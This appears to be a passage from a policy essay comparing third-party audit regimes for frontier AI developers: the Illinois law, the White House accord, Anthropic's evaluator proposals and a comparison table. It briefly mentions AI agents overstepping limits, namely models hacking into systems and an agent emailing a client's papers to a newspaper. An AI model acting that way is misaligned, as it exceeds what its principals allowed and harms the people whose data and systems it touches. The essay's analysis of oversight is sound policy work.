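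The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third-party auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings.

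Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditors' report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain their method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

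These terms would rule out a higher fee for a clean report, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. Unlike the post-Enron rules, the Illinois law has no list of other services that auditors are barred from selling to their clients. It does require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and disclose conflicts of interest. Even state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

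A larger limitation is that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law's own requirements, chiefly that it write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer decides how demanding that framework is. An auditor could find full compliance without testing a model, so a clean report would show that the developer followed its framework, not that its models are safe. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an agent that emails a client's papers to a newspaper would fall far below the threshold.

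Other states are working on who may act as an auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures. SB 813 has a state agency convene groups to write standards, and AB 1405 creates a register and prohibits unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California measures, so it is not a neutral judge of their merits. Still, registration would address who may act as an auditor, which Illinois leaves mostly to the developer.

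### The White House accord and its gap

At federal level, the United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord on frontier models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
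2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor before settling the standards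 it will be audited against.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could commission a thorough investigation, another could hire the firm that designed its controls to do a narrow one, and both could claim to have kept the commitment. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and accreditation where appropriate. Schellman already sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from such rules, but the accord's published terms support the criticism. The signatories could easily fix the problem by adopting existing terms such as AEF-1, the standard that supporters of embedded evaluators cite.

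The federal government can also check models itself. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary, and customers can't tell how thorough the tests are. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

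Congress has not required outside checks, though the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, has a subtitle that covers independent verification.

### What Anthropic and its chief executive propose

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for companies such as Anthropic, which he runs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. That wait could matter to evaluators as much as access does, since METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI.

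Anthropic (2026) proposed detailed rules for evaluators in June. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, use the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review, including whether it agreed with the developer's overall risk assessment and considered the redactions appropriate. The developer could protect confidential material but generally could not stop the evaluator from criticising its conduct.

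The June document also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random in high-stakes cases, with the work paid for by public money or a common industry fund. These measures are close to the rules that reduced false reports in Gujarat, but Anthropic presents random assignment and pooled funding as options and proposes nothing like Gujarat's surprise re-checks.

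### Whether compulsory audits become a formality or a shield

Local Law 144 shows that a compulsory audit can achieve little if few companies publish one and hardly anyone checks. An audit can also become a formality if the auditor has no good test to apply. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A law that required annual audits before such tests existed might mainly produce reviews of paperwork.

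Anthropic proposes letting a government agency reject an evaluation if the evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough, or had too little time or access. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. This would make developers care about the quality of the audit, but the agency would need enough experts to recognise a poor one.

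Government testing might avoid the need for a private market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contains comments on a framework that would require models to be evaluated by CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, before release. One comment is that with only about five frontier companies, government-run assessments could be faster than building a market of assessors from scratch. Another is that the framework would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. Anthropic also thinks a government evaluator could eventually replace private ones.

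Audits may also protect the companies they are supposed to control, because a developer sued over an accident could cite a clean report as proof that it had been careful. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have gone further by letting a certified developer use its certificate as a defence against some injury claims. Under Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, complying with a federal regime would not by itself bring immunity or a presumption against liability. The Illinois law offers no general immunity for passing an audit, but its ban on misleading safety statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A clean audit might help a developer argue that its statement qualified.

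Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that keep out competitors. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

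The cost of an audit is weak evidence for the charge of regulatory capture, at least under the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, and for a developer at that threshold the higher figure is about 0.12% of a year's revenue. The concern is more serious if large customers begin to demand the same audits from every supplier. Desai warns that an assessment too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market, and wants requirements to match the risks. Random assignment of auditors and a ban on safe harbours would also make audits less useful to large developers, whatever their motives for supporting them.

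### The regimes compared

None of the regimes below requires a second writer for an agent's actions. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who writes the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control | Law; applies from December 2027 | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| AI Act, notified body for biometrics | Law; applies from December 2027 | Notified body, or a public authority for some public users | Provider, except for those users | Provider, normally | Provider, plus the body's own tests if needed |
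| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Developer and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Developer | Developer, normally | Developer and evaluators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | In use; voluntary | Certification body | Operator | Operator | Mostly the operator |
| Local Law 144 | In force | Independent auditor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor supplies data; auditor calculates |
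| Illinois law | Law; audits from 2028 | Third-party auditor | Developer | Developer; fee cannot depend on findings | Mostly the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Company and external auditor | Company | Company | Mostly the company |
| US review before release | In use; voluntary | Federal government | Federal government | Federal government, presumably | Not public |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | Developer, or random assignment in high-stakes cases | Open; public or pooled funding suggested | Developer and evaluator |
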